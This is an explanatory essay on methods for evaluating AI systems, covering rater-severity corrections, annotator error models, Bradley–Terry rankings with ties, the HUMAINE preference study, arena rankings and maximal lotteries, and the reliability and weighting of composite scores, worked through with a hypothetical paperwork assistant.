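Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used the model to correct ratings in an old OpenAI dataset. Fifteen people had rated summaries of news articles from 19 sources, most of them AI models. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. The researchers conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

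This explanation is open to doubt because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and a rater who is equally harsh on all 19 has little effect on their order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a version that included all the sources. Separate fits don't guarantee a common scale, so the fitting may have contributed as much to the new ranking as the raters did. The researchers call their results a proof of concept.

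Severity can still be a large problem, and correlations don't reveal it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 AI graders had similar correlations with human essay scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating the graders on essays with human scores removed the overall offset but not their disagreements about particular essays. The developer could try calibrating human annotators the same way, by having each of them label a few dozen letters that experts have already scored.

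Without expert scores, the model usually measures severity relative to the average annotator, so it can't show that strict annotators are right. Suppose most annotators don't notice that the assistant's letters never mention the right to appeal. An annotator who deducts a point for this each time will count as severe, and the correction will add the point back.

If she deducts points only from letters with wrong deadlines, one severity value will describe her labels poorly. *Rating the Raters* explains that the Rasch tradition treats a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the construct, rather than as a reason to adjust the model. The developer should therefore read the letters where her labels differ from the model's predictions before correcting her labels. The procedure may also be the cause. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* reports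 that close analyses have repeatedly traced apparent inconsistency among annotators to the rating protocol.

### Estimating who makes which mistakes

An annotator's severity is too crude a measure for a question such as whether a letter contains a wrong deadline, because annotators can miss mistakes or raise false alarms. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate both error rates without an answer key. The calculation can start by treating the majority vote as correct and estimating each annotator's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to recompute the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

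For example, suppose 10 per cent of letters have a wrong deadline. Annotator A catches 90 per cent of these, while B and C catch 30 per cent each, and all three wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound letters. If only A flags a letter, the odds that its deadline is wrong are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.05) × (0.7 / 0.95)² ≈ 1.09

This is a probability of 52 per cent, whereas a majority vote would have passed the letter.

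But the method has to infer from the labels that A is the better annotator, and sometimes it infers the opposite. Suppose all five annotators flag the same 100 letters with obvious errors, and one of them, a former claims handler, also flags 50 letters with subtle errors. By majority vote, only the first 100 letters are wrong, so the other four annotators appear to catch every error. Because those four did not flag the subtle errors, the method rates the 50 letters as almost certainly sound and counts the expert's flags on them as false alarms. Collecting more letters of the same kind would only strengthen this mistake.

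The method fails here because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but these four share a blind spot. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the method by estimating how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easily people can guess the answer. This accounts for hard items, but the labels alone may still not show whether the expert or the other four are right. Planting subtle errors in some of the letters would show who is right.

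Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, estimate similar error rates but keep the probabilities instead of settling on one answer. The letter that only A flagged would get a credit of 0.48, and a system's score is the average credit of its letters. Bonagiri and colleagues want rankings that don't depend on which annotators took part, so they drop annotators at random and correlate the new ranking with the original. They report more stable rankings than with majority voting, on both simulated and real data, and prove that the ranking becomes perfectly stable as the number of items grows.

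The proof assumes that the model of annotators' errors is correct. Stability is also a limited goal, since an alphabetical list of the systems would be perfectly stable. Because the calculation starts from the majority vote, STABLEVAL would probably also give the 50 subtly wrong letters nearly full credit.

Both methods also assume that each item has a correct answer. For one of their four datasets, Bonagiri and colleagues converted people's preferences between chatbot answers into "incorrect", "partial" and "correct". Someone with an unusual taste for short answers would then seem to make many mistakes. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes an alternative for such cases that sorts annotators into groups with similar perspectives and gives each text a separate score for each group.

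### Comparisons and ties

Comparisons need a different model. The Bradley–Terry model gives every system a strength, π, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πi / (πi + πj)

A system with a strength of 2 should beat one with a strength of 1 in two comparisons out of three. The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B two times out of three and B beats C equally often, A should beat C four times out of five.

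Davidson's extension adds ties, using a parameter ν for how readily people call them:

P(i beats j) = πi / (πi + πj + ν√(πiπj))

P(tie) = ν√(πiπj) / (πi + πj + ν√(πiπj))

The table shows the results for strengths of 2 and 1:

| ν | Stronger system wins | Tie | Weaker system wins | Stronger system's score, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 19% | 27% | 63% |
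| 5 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 55% |

The stronger system wins twice as often as it loses in every row, but its lead in points shrinks as ties become more common. A small lead in points can therefore mean that two systems are similar or that people rarely pick a winner.

Neither version of the model records how much better the winner was. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, people might prefer a system's answers more than half the time and still not want the system because it occasionally fails catastrophically. For example, an assistant could win 90 per cent of its comparisons by writing slightly better letters nine times out of ten, even if it gets the deadline wrong the tenth time.

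### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used Davidson's extension in HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 AI models by 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Participants came from 22 overlapping groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. They chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or a tie on each of five dimensions.

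Sending both models the same messages makes the comparison more controlled but less natural. If one model asks a useful question, the user's reply also goes to the other model, which did not ask the question.

Four of the dimensions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated six models on 30 qualities. Factor analysis showed that participants barely distinguished many of these. Versions with three and five factors produced impossible estimates, and in a confirmatory test, the correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning came out above 1. Petrova and colleagues settled on four dimensions:

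- core task performance and reasoning
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- communication style and presentation
- trust, ethics and safety

They then added "overall winner" themselves. The other four dimensions had Cronbach's alphas of 0.89 to 0.97 in the pilot, where each was measured with six or eight items. The main study asked for only one three-way choice per dimension, so the alphas don't show how reliable its answers were.

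Petrova and colleagues estimated an overall strength for each model and adjustments for users' age, ethnicity and politics. They then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the census population. Suppose a model's strength is 0.3 higher among younger users and 0.3 lower among older ones. If the sample is evenly split but 60 per cent of the population is older, reweighting lowers the model's overall strength by 0.06. Reweighting corrects for having too few older people in the sample, but not for differences between older people who take paid online studies and others their age.

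Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of the 28 models, though newer models have since replaced it. Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

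Some of this movement must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should have affected the rankings by ethnicity and politics about as much as those by age. The larger shifts by age therefore probably reflect some real differences in taste.

The most puzzling result is the number of ties. People called a tie in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 per cent on the overall winner. Several explanations are possible:

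| Explanation | What a tie would mean | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The models are equal | Both were safe enough | Include a model with known faults and see if ties fall |
| Users can't observe the quality | "I don't know which to trust" | Offer "cannot tell" as a separate answer |
| The question is unclear | One seemed more reliable, the other more ethical | Ask about each quality separately |

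All three probably contributed. Popular topics included sport and cooking, which give a model few chances to behave unethically. Health was the most common topic, but most users couldn't have checked medical advice during a 15-minute task. The question also combined reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe or that ordinary conversations rarely reveal differences in safety, and they recommend testing models with scenarios designed to reveal them. Until someone runs such tests, the 65 per cent is not evidence that the models are equally trustworthy.

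A low tie rate also doesn't show that "overall winner" is a better measure. It shows only that people picked a winner, a decisiveness that Petrova and colleagues call "discriminative power". They may have picked it for a poor reason, such as its length or friendliness.

All three authors work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Their criticism of unpaid, self-selected voters and their case for representative samples both suit its business. They have released the data, so others can check the rankings, but not whether participants from another source would have produced the same rankings.

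### Public arenas

Public arenas such as LMArena rank models by the votes of anyone who visits. Petrova and colleagues object that voters are self-selected, often judge after little interaction and give only one overall verdict. Each vote records which answer a visitor preferred on a topic they chose. Style control can adjust for how the answers look, but not for who votes or what they ask about.

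Companies can also affect the rankings by choosing what to enter. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Singh and others that documented undisclosed private testing and other forms of gaming. Private testing can raise a score even if no variant is better than the rest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

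A reasonable defence of private testing is that, if the variants really differ, choosing the one people like best gives users a better product. An arena can keep this benefit and remove the bias by discarding the private votes and rating the released variant on new votes.

Rankings can also change because of which other models take part. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of votes and C in 60 per cent, while B beats C in 75 per cent. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows total wins:

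| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Against A, B and C | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15 |
| With a copy of C added | 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.80 | 0.40 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.90 |

Adding the copy puts B first, although A still beats every other model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry rankings for both results. These results are especially relevant to AI because companies often release several similar models.

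### When groups prefer different models

Sometimes no ranking fits the votes. Suppose a third of users rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every user is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry would give the models equal strengths and predict an even split for every pair, but the votes split 67 to 33.

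A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. With these probabilities, a model drawn at random wins at least half of its votes, on average, against any opponent. In this example each model gets a third. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100 per cent. Adding copies of a model splits that model's probability among the copies and leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged.

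Khalaf and colleagues show that a small change in who votes can greatly change such a lottery. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20. If 51 per cent of voters are English speakers, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and gets all the probability. If 49 per cent are, models 1 and 3 get 49.5 per cent each and model 2 gets 1 per cent.

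They propose robust lotteries, which maximize the worst-case win rate over a range of plausible mixtures of voters. When they split LMArena votes into four groups by language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and gave a better guarantee to the worst-served group.

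That guarantee depends on which groups the analyst chooses. A split by language could still hide a disagreement between younger and older users. The guarantee also holds only on average over random draws, so an individual user might get a model that most people in her group dislike. The set of four models may be more useful than the probabilities, because a company that wants to offer several could use it as a shortlist. If the developer of the paperwork assistant knows which language a user writes in, it can skip the lottery and give her the model that speakers of that language prefer.

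## Merging surveys, labels and perceptions into one score

Votes record only which answer people prefer. The developer of the paperwork assistant also has experts' labels of accuracy, a trust questionnaire and users' reports of usefulness. Merging them into a composite score, one number formed from several measures, would make it easy to name a winner, but it makes sense only if the developer can explain how the measures relate to one another and to what it wants to claim.

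### Signs of a quality or parts of an index

A user who trusts an AI assistant will tend to agree with both "I am confident in its drafts" and "I would send its letters unchecked." Her trust causes both answers, so they should correlate. Researchers call such answers reflective indicators.

Helpfulness may work differently. Suppose the developer decides that a helpful letter needs correct facts, some comfort and clear next steps. These are formative indicators, parts that together make up an index:

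helpfulness = w₁ × facts + w₂ × comfort + w₃ × next steps

The w's are weights. A letter can have excellent facts and no comfort at all, so the parts need not correlate.

*Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators*, a paper on children's behaviour problems, quotes a simple test from Bollen and Diamantopoulos, which is whether the construct would probably change if the indicator did. If the assistant starts to include the right appeal deadline, its letters become more helpful, so the deadline is a formative indicator. If a user ticks 5 instead of 3 by mistake, her trust in the assistant doesn't change, so her answer is a reflective indicator.

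| | Reflective indicators | Formative indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correlations | Clearly positive | Any, including negative |
| Effect of dropping one | Less precision | A different construct |
| Evidence needed | Factor structure and internal consistency | Coverage of every part, a reason for each weight, and little overlap between parts |

Some studies need both kinds of evidence. *An empirical study of augmented analytics adoption* reports Cronbach's alphas of 0.77 to 0.88 for its eight reflective scales. For a four-part formative construct, it instead reports that each part had a significant weight, between 0.27 and 0.37, and checks whether the parts overlapped too much.

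Using the wrong evidence can damage a measure. If comfort correlates weakly with facts and next steps, dropping it will raise alpha, but "helpfulness" will no longer include comfort. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* warns that researchers who confuse the two kinds may delete indicators that the construct needs.

The data can't always show whether indicators are signs of one attribute or its ingredients. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* examines an index built from six word counts and concludes that its data cannot settle which of the two the counts are. The developer has to decide from the definition of the construct, preferably before calculating alpha.

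Most composites that mix labels with surveys are formative, meaning that the developer defines "overall quality" by choosing the parts and their weights. It is not a hidden quality that causes both experts to find few wrong deadlines and users to feel confident. Some researchers doubt that such an index measures anything, so it may be safer to call it a summary.

### People, outputs and systems

A trust score describes a user, while an accuracy label describes an answer. To score a system, the developer has to average both, and can do so in more than one way.

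Suppose ten heavy users receive 90 answers each, with an average label of 4.5, and 100 light users receive one answer each, with an average of 2.5. The average over answers is 4.3, which describes a typical answer, but the average over users is about 2.7, which describes a typical user's experience. If the developer adds an average over answers to an average over users to form a composite score, heavy users will dominate the first average and hardly affect the second.

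A correlation found among users can also reverse when systems are compared. Within each version of the assistant, users who get more accurate letters may trust it more. Yet the most accurate version may be the least trusted, perhaps because it contradicts people more often. A correlation among users therefore doesn't show that trust can stand in for accuracy in comparisons between systems. If there are only three systems, a correlation between their averages has only three data points.

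Reliability also depends on the level of analysis. Lai (2020) defines separate reliability coefficients for constructs that belong to individuals and for those that members of a group share. A questionnaire may distinguish trusting users from wary ones very well but be poor at distinguishing two assistants that people trust about equally.

### Separating a quality from its method

Users who report high trust usually also report high usefulness. They may trust the assistant because it is useful, or they may be in a good mood and answer every question favourably. Measuring each quality with at least two methods, as in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, helps to distinguish these explanations.

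Suppose 300 users each complete one session and fill in a survey. Experts watch recordings of the sessions and label how much each user trusted the assistant and how useful it was to her. The matrix shows the correlations, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Trust, survey | Usefulness, survey | Trust, expert | Usefulness, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, survey | (0.90) | | | |
| Usefulness, survey | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
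| Trust, expert | 0.30 | 0.24 | (0.75) | |
| Usefulness, expert | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.78) |

The two correlations of 0.30 compare the same quality across methods. Campbell and Fiske wanted such correlations to be clearly above zero, and these are. They should also exceed the correlations between different qualities measured by different methods, and 0.30 is only slightly above 0.24. Finally, they should exceed the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method, but they are far below the 0.75 correlation between trust and usefulness within the survey.

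A rough estimate of how much the survey's method contributes to its scores assumes that the survey and the experts measure each quality equally well and share no biases. Each quality then explains about 30 per cent of the variance in its survey score. Even if trust and usefulness were perfectly correlated, they would produce a correlation of only 0.30 between the two survey scores. The actual correlation is 0.75, so at least 0.45 must come from something the answers share because they are on the same form. The scores therefore reflect the survey's method more than trust or usefulness, despite reliabilities of about 0.9.

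That conclusion depends on how accurate the experts' labels are, though. If the labels correlated at only 0.35 with users' real trust and the survey correlated at 0.86, the two would again correlate at 0.30, but the survey would be a good measure. This is a serious possibility because experts can see a user hesitate but can't see how confident she feels. An interview the next day might be a better second method than expert labels, but a second questionnaire on the same screen would hardly count as a separate method.

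Two measures of the same trait can correlate significantly and still fail the stricter criteria for validity. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the personalities of AI-simulated users. Two methods of measuring the same trait correlated significantly in 99 per cent of 360 tests. That correlation exceeded those between different traits measured by the same method in only 71 per cent of tests, and 68 per cent met all three criteria. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the approach to whole systems by examining whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do.

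*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviews a study of 514 adults in which scores on an objective test of AI knowledge correlated at 0.58 with another objective test but only 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy. Pooling three comparisons between tests and self-ratings gave a correlation of 0.055, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.16. All three came from one research programme, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. The self-ratings may be poor measures of knowledge or good measures of confidence, but it would not make sense to average them with the test scores in either case.

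### When stated priorities match ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter when researchers link a survey to ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested whether people who say factuality matters more to them also reward factual responses more. They used PRISM, in which people said what they valued in an AI and then rated replies from several models. Their sample had 1,396 people, 29,347 responses and 21 models.

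They first converted each person's importance ratings for seven attributes into z-scores, which give her relative priorities. They then compared responses to the same message. In simplified form, their model was

rating = baseline for the conversation + Σ (b + g × priority) × attribute + effects of model and position

The sum runs over the seven attributes. Here b is the usual reward for an attribute, and g is the extra reward when a person's priority for it is one standard deviation higher. If people's stated priorities match what they reward, g should be positive.

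To estimate g, Chen and colleagues needed a measure of each attribute, and they tried three:

| Representation | Example for factuality | Average g, tested alone | Average g, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Perceived profile | Other participants' average rating of the model's factuality | 0.93 | 0.85 |

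Stated priorities matched ratings when Chen and colleagues measured the attribute using other people's perceptions (profiles), but not when they used a single text feature (proxies). The difference of 0.85 between profiles and proxies is unlikely to be due to chance. The lens composites fell in between, but could not be statistically distinguished from either.

A simple explanation for the text-proxy results is that the proxies were bad. Numbers and capitalized words had almost no association with how factual people found a response, and a letter with three wrong dates would score well on that measure. Chen and colleagues had no independent labels of factual accuracy to check the proxies against. An evaluator who had tried only the text proxies might have reached a more complicated conclusion, that people don't know what they want.

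The comparison also mixes units, because a text proxy describes one response, while a profile averages many people's perceptions of a model. Averaging reduces noise, which may explain part of the profiles' advantage. It would be fairer to compare text proxies with perceptions of individual responses, collected from several independent raters.

The profiles may mainly capture general quality, since the seven attributes' profiles correlated at 0.92 on average across the 21 models. When Chen and colleagues removed the part common to all seven, the average g was 0.29, still clearly above zero. When they paired each priority with the wrong attribute's profile, the average was −0.06. So the profiles carry some information about particular attributes. The comparison of representations was exploratory because the researchers added it after writing their analysis plan.

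Some of the strongest influences on ratings were not covered by the survey. With the other features held constant, a response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. People's relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded it less later. The researchers' software detected only about a fifth of such requests, so this result applies to people who asked explicitly.

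Finally, Chen and colleagues tested whether knowing about a person helps to predict which of two responses she will rate higher. A model trained on everyone's ratings together was right for 65.8 per cent of pairs. Adding people's stated priorities, in any of four ways, produced no detectable improvement. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, while a better model with no personal information gained 1.11 points. Most people had held only about six conversations, so longer histories might help more.

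This matters to anyone who wants users to set the weights of a composite score. The developer could ask people how much they care about accuracy, comfort and clarity, and weight its measures accordingly. The resulting score might fairly reflect what users think should count, but the developer should not expect it to predict which letters they will choose.

### Three assistants, three rankings

Suppose the developer compares three assistants. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that experts labelled correct, trust is a survey average from 1 to 7, and usefulness is a user rating from 0 to 100. To put these on one scale, the developer sets the lowest system to 0 and the highest to 1 on each measure:

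rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

| System | Accuracy | Trust | Usefulness | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | User measures averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 → 1.00 | 4.8 → 0.00 | 60 → 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 84 → 0.40 | 5.4 → 0.75 | 72 → 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| C | 80 → 0.00 | 5.6 → 1.00 | 70 → 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

With equal weights, the systems rank B, C, A. Giving accuracy 60 per cent of the weight changes the order to A, B, C. The last column averages trust and usefulness into one "user" score before combining it with accuracy. This raises accuracy's weight from a third to a half, and the order becomes B, A, C.

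Even with equal weights, the rescaling determines how much a difference on one measure counts relative to a difference on another. In this example, 10 points of accuracy count as much as 0.8 of a point of trust or 12 points of usefulness, only because those are the gaps between the best and worst of the three systems. If the systems had differed by only 0.1 in trust, that gap would have counted as much as 10 points of accuracy.

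The exchange rate can change when the set of systems changes. Suppose the developer adds system D, with 20 for accuracy, 5.0 for trust and 65 for usefulness. D is worse than both B and C on every measure, so adding it shouldn't affect which of them ranks higher. But accuracy now runs from 20 to 90, and B's four-point lead over C shrinks from 0.40 to 0.06 on the rescaled measure. With equal weights, C scores 0.90 and B 0.89, so C moves ahead.

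Fixed endpoints prevent this reversal. If the developer rescales accuracy and usefulness using endpoints of 0 and 100, and trust using endpoints of 1 and 7, B scores 0.764, C 0.756 and A 0.711, whether or not D is included. The developer is still choosing to count one point of trust as much as about 17 points of accuracy, but it can now state that ratio in advance, and other people can object to it.

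They might well object to including trust at all. C is the most trusted system and the least accurate, so its users may be more likely to send a letter with a wrong deadline. Adding trust to the score rewards the developer for making people confident in a less accurate system.

### A published trust formula

Published formulas can have the same problems. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*, propose a trust score for datasets about companies' environmental and social records. It applies a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1 to a weighted sum:

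trust = curve(a₁ × credibility + a₂ × reliability + a₃ × intimacy − a₄ × self-serving purpose)

"Intimacy" means how closely people and AI work together on the data. Each of the four components is itself a weighted average of smaller measures. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no method for setting the weights. They tried the formula on data about one company and got a score of 0.56.

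The curve turns a weighted sum of zero into 0.50, so a score of 0.56 is only 0.06 above what a dataset would get for scoring zero on every component. For credibility, Cai and colleagues weighted three measures equally and got 0.81. They left out a fourth, on whether outsiders can audit and trace the data, because they considered it inapplicable to a small case study. If they had counted it as zero, with equal weight, credibility would have been 0.61.

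The formula also lowers the trust score for some things that should raise it. Disclosing more assumptions lowers the score because it raises the "self-serving purpose" component, which the formula subtracts. Using outside data lowers the score too, although the paper calls such data essential. Better weights would not fix either problem. The developer can catch such errors by improving one input at a time and checking that the composite score rises.

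Differences in measurement may make composite scores disagree more than differences in weighting do. Sustainability ratings from different agencies correlate at between 0.38 and 0.71. Research cited by Cai and colleagues attributed 56 per cent of the disagreement to differences in how agencies measured the same thing, 38 per cent to differences in what they covered, and 6 per cent to differences in weighting. An evaluator who tries many weights but only one measure of each quality may therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

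### How reliable a composite is

If the errors in different measures are unrelated, a composite's reliability is

1 − Σwᵢ²σᵢ²(1 − ρᵢ) / σC²

For each measure i, wᵢ is its weight, σᵢ² its variance and ρᵢ its reliability. σC² is the variance of the composite. The sum in the formula is the error variance that the measures contribute to the composite.

Suppose accuracy, usefulness and trust have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Each has a weight of one third and a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated. The composite's error variance is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 9, or 0.10. Its total variance is 3 / 9, or 0.33, so its reliability is 1 − 0.10 / 0.33, or 0.70.

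The three measures have nothing in common, so a composite, like a questionnaire with a high alpha, can be reliable without measuring one thing.

If the measures all correlated at 0.5, reliability would rise to 0.85, because their real differences would add up while their errors would not. Even if the measures were uncorrelated, changing the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would also raise reliability to about 0.85, and putting all the weight on accuracy would raise it to 0.90. A developer who chose weights to maximize reliability would therefore discard what users said, even if it cared a great deal about their experience.

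The formula gives too high a figure when errors are related, as they may be for trust and usefulness because both come from the same form. The technical documentation for ROAR, a reading assessment from Stanford University, gives a more general formula that allows for related errors. To use it, the developer would have to estimate how strongly the errors are related, for example by surveying some users twice.

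### Do reliability problems multiply?

In August 2026, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argued that measurement problems compound in tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. An evaluator often generates tasks with one AI model, has another play the user, and then scores the result automatically. Caban assigns each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

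total validity ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of the signal, 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 leaves 42 per cent.

This doesn't apply to a composite of separate measures, because averaging lets their errors offset one another instead of passing each error on, as a chain of stages does. The composite above had a reliability of 0.70, while the product of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 is about 0.32. *Estimating the reliability of composite scores summary* reports reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.94 for a composite of two units, in a worked example based on exams in England. The figure depended on the weights and the statistical model, but even the lowest was higher than the reliability of the less reliable unit.

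Multiplying the shares of variance that survive each stage is correct when each stage depends only on the one before it and adds its own independent noise. Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound and does not prove it. He also says that it holds as an upper limit even when the stages share biases. That need not be true. If the simulated user makes some conversations too easy and the judge marks those same conversations more strictly, the errors partly cancel, and the validity of the final score can exceed the product.

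Averaging over a thousand tasks removes most random errors but not shared biases, so low agreement on single tasks doesn't limit how valid an agent's overall score can be.

Caban's three quantities are also hard to combine. V₁ is a distance between sets of tasks, V₂ is an intraclass correlation and V₃ is a coefficient of agreement between raters. In practice, he estimates V₁ and V₂ from whatever figures other studies have published. For example, he bases V₁ for the retail tasks in a test called τ-bench on the finding that agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the test's airline tasks.

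He could not calculate a total for any of the benchmarks he examined. Three of the four score results with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater to compare it with. For the fourth, nobody has published the relevant comparison with people. The warning that errors multiply therefore remains plausible but has no measured example.

Caban's point about fixed rules is stronger than his formula. A rule that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris" will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." Because the rule is perfectly consistent, no coefficient of agreement would reveal the mistake.

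He also surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Five of those 26 had no rating study of their own, and excluding them leaves 21 of 50. He chose the papers to illustrate different failings, so the share is weak evidence about the whole field.

### One score or a profile

A profile reports each measure separately. For the three assistants, it would show that A is the most accurate, B the most useful and C the most trusted. Readers could also see that choosing C over A means accepting ten more wrong answers per hundred, which they can't see from the composite score.

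Anyone choosing between AI systems on several measures has to weigh those measures against each other. A manager who receives separate scores will do this in her head, perhaps differently on different days, and nobody can check her weights. A written formula is at least consistent and open to criticism, which is the usual defence of a single score. This is a good reason to write down how a decision was made, but a weaker reason to publish only the total, because other readers may be making different decisions.

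For some measures, it is unclear whether a higher score is better. Verí's review distinguishes reliance, trust and dependency. One questionnaire in it separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative reliance on AI. Trust scales measure people's judgement of the system and predict whether they intend to rely on it. A dependency scale covers preoccupation, withdrawal and harm to the user's life, and people with higher scores tended to perform worse on tasks. If a developer averaged all three into a "user engagement" score, a user who could not stop consulting the assistant might score highest and be counted as a success.

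Verí also describes an alternative to weighted totals, in which a system or person must meet a minimum on each essential measure. In his example from workplace training, a high knowledge score would not make up for giving an AI agent permission to change files during a task that only required reading them. The developer could likewise require 85 per cent accuracy before considering usefulness, in which case only A would pass.

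Minimums have a drawback too, because sampling error can decide whether a system passes. B misses the threshold by one point, but if its score comes from 500 labelled answers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so B might well pass with another sample. Verí stresses that no study in his review tested whether such rules lead to better decisions than weighted totals. Minimums make most sense where a failure is so serious that nothing could compensate for it, such as a missed appeal deadline.

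Whichever form the developer publishes, others can test it only if they have the underlying data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release every item, the system's response and its score. Its authors have built an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items. They point out that educational testing standards call for evidence about a test's internal structure when someone interprets a single total as a summary of ability.

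One of their analyses shows why. They grouped the questions in a test of basic deduction by which models got them right. Questions whose correct answer was "wolf" fell almost entirely into one group, those with the answer "sheep" into another, and those with "mouse" or "cat" into a third. The scores seemed to depend partly on which animal a model tended to name, which the total score would not have revealed.

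The paper answers two objections to releasing evaluation data. Developers could train on released test items, but evaluators can delay publication or restrict access. Preparing the data takes work, but the responses already exist, and shared formats reduce the effort. Human ratings are harder to release because the rated text may contain private information, such as the address and medical history in a user's letter about a refused insurance claim. The developer could release each rater's scores under a pseudonym and withhold the letters. Outsiders could then recalculate the composite score with other weights, but they couldn't judge whether the labels were right.

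### When a composite is defensible

A composite score is easiest to defend when it serves one named decision and the people affected would accept the trade-offs it implies. A higher value must be better on every part. The developer should choose the measures, endpoints and weights before seeing the results, and give a reason for each. If the parts are reflective indicators of one construct, such as several questions about confidence, the correlations between them can support combining them into a total. If the parts are formative, the developer instead has to defend the choice of parts and how much a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

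It should then check how far the ranking depends on its choices. For the three assistants, using the original rescaling and equal weights except where the table says otherwise, the results would be:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Vary accuracy's weight and split the rest equally | C leads below 0.09, B from there to 0.59, and A above that |
| Leave out accuracy | C, B, A |
| Leave out trust | B, A, C |
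| Leave out usefulness | B leads, with A and C tied |
| Use fixed endpoints | B, C, A |
| Add system D | C moves ahead of B |

B leads over a wide range of weights, which is some support for choosing it. A leads only if accuracy gets nearly 60 per cent of the weight or more, so the choice between them depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

The developer should also repeat the calculation on random resamples of its users, answers and annotators to see how often the order changes. With fixed endpoints, B leads C by only 0.009. If each accuracy figure comes from 500 answers, sampling error in those figures alone gives that lead a standard error of about 0.008. The developer should report B and C as tied on the composite and publish the three separate measures beside it.
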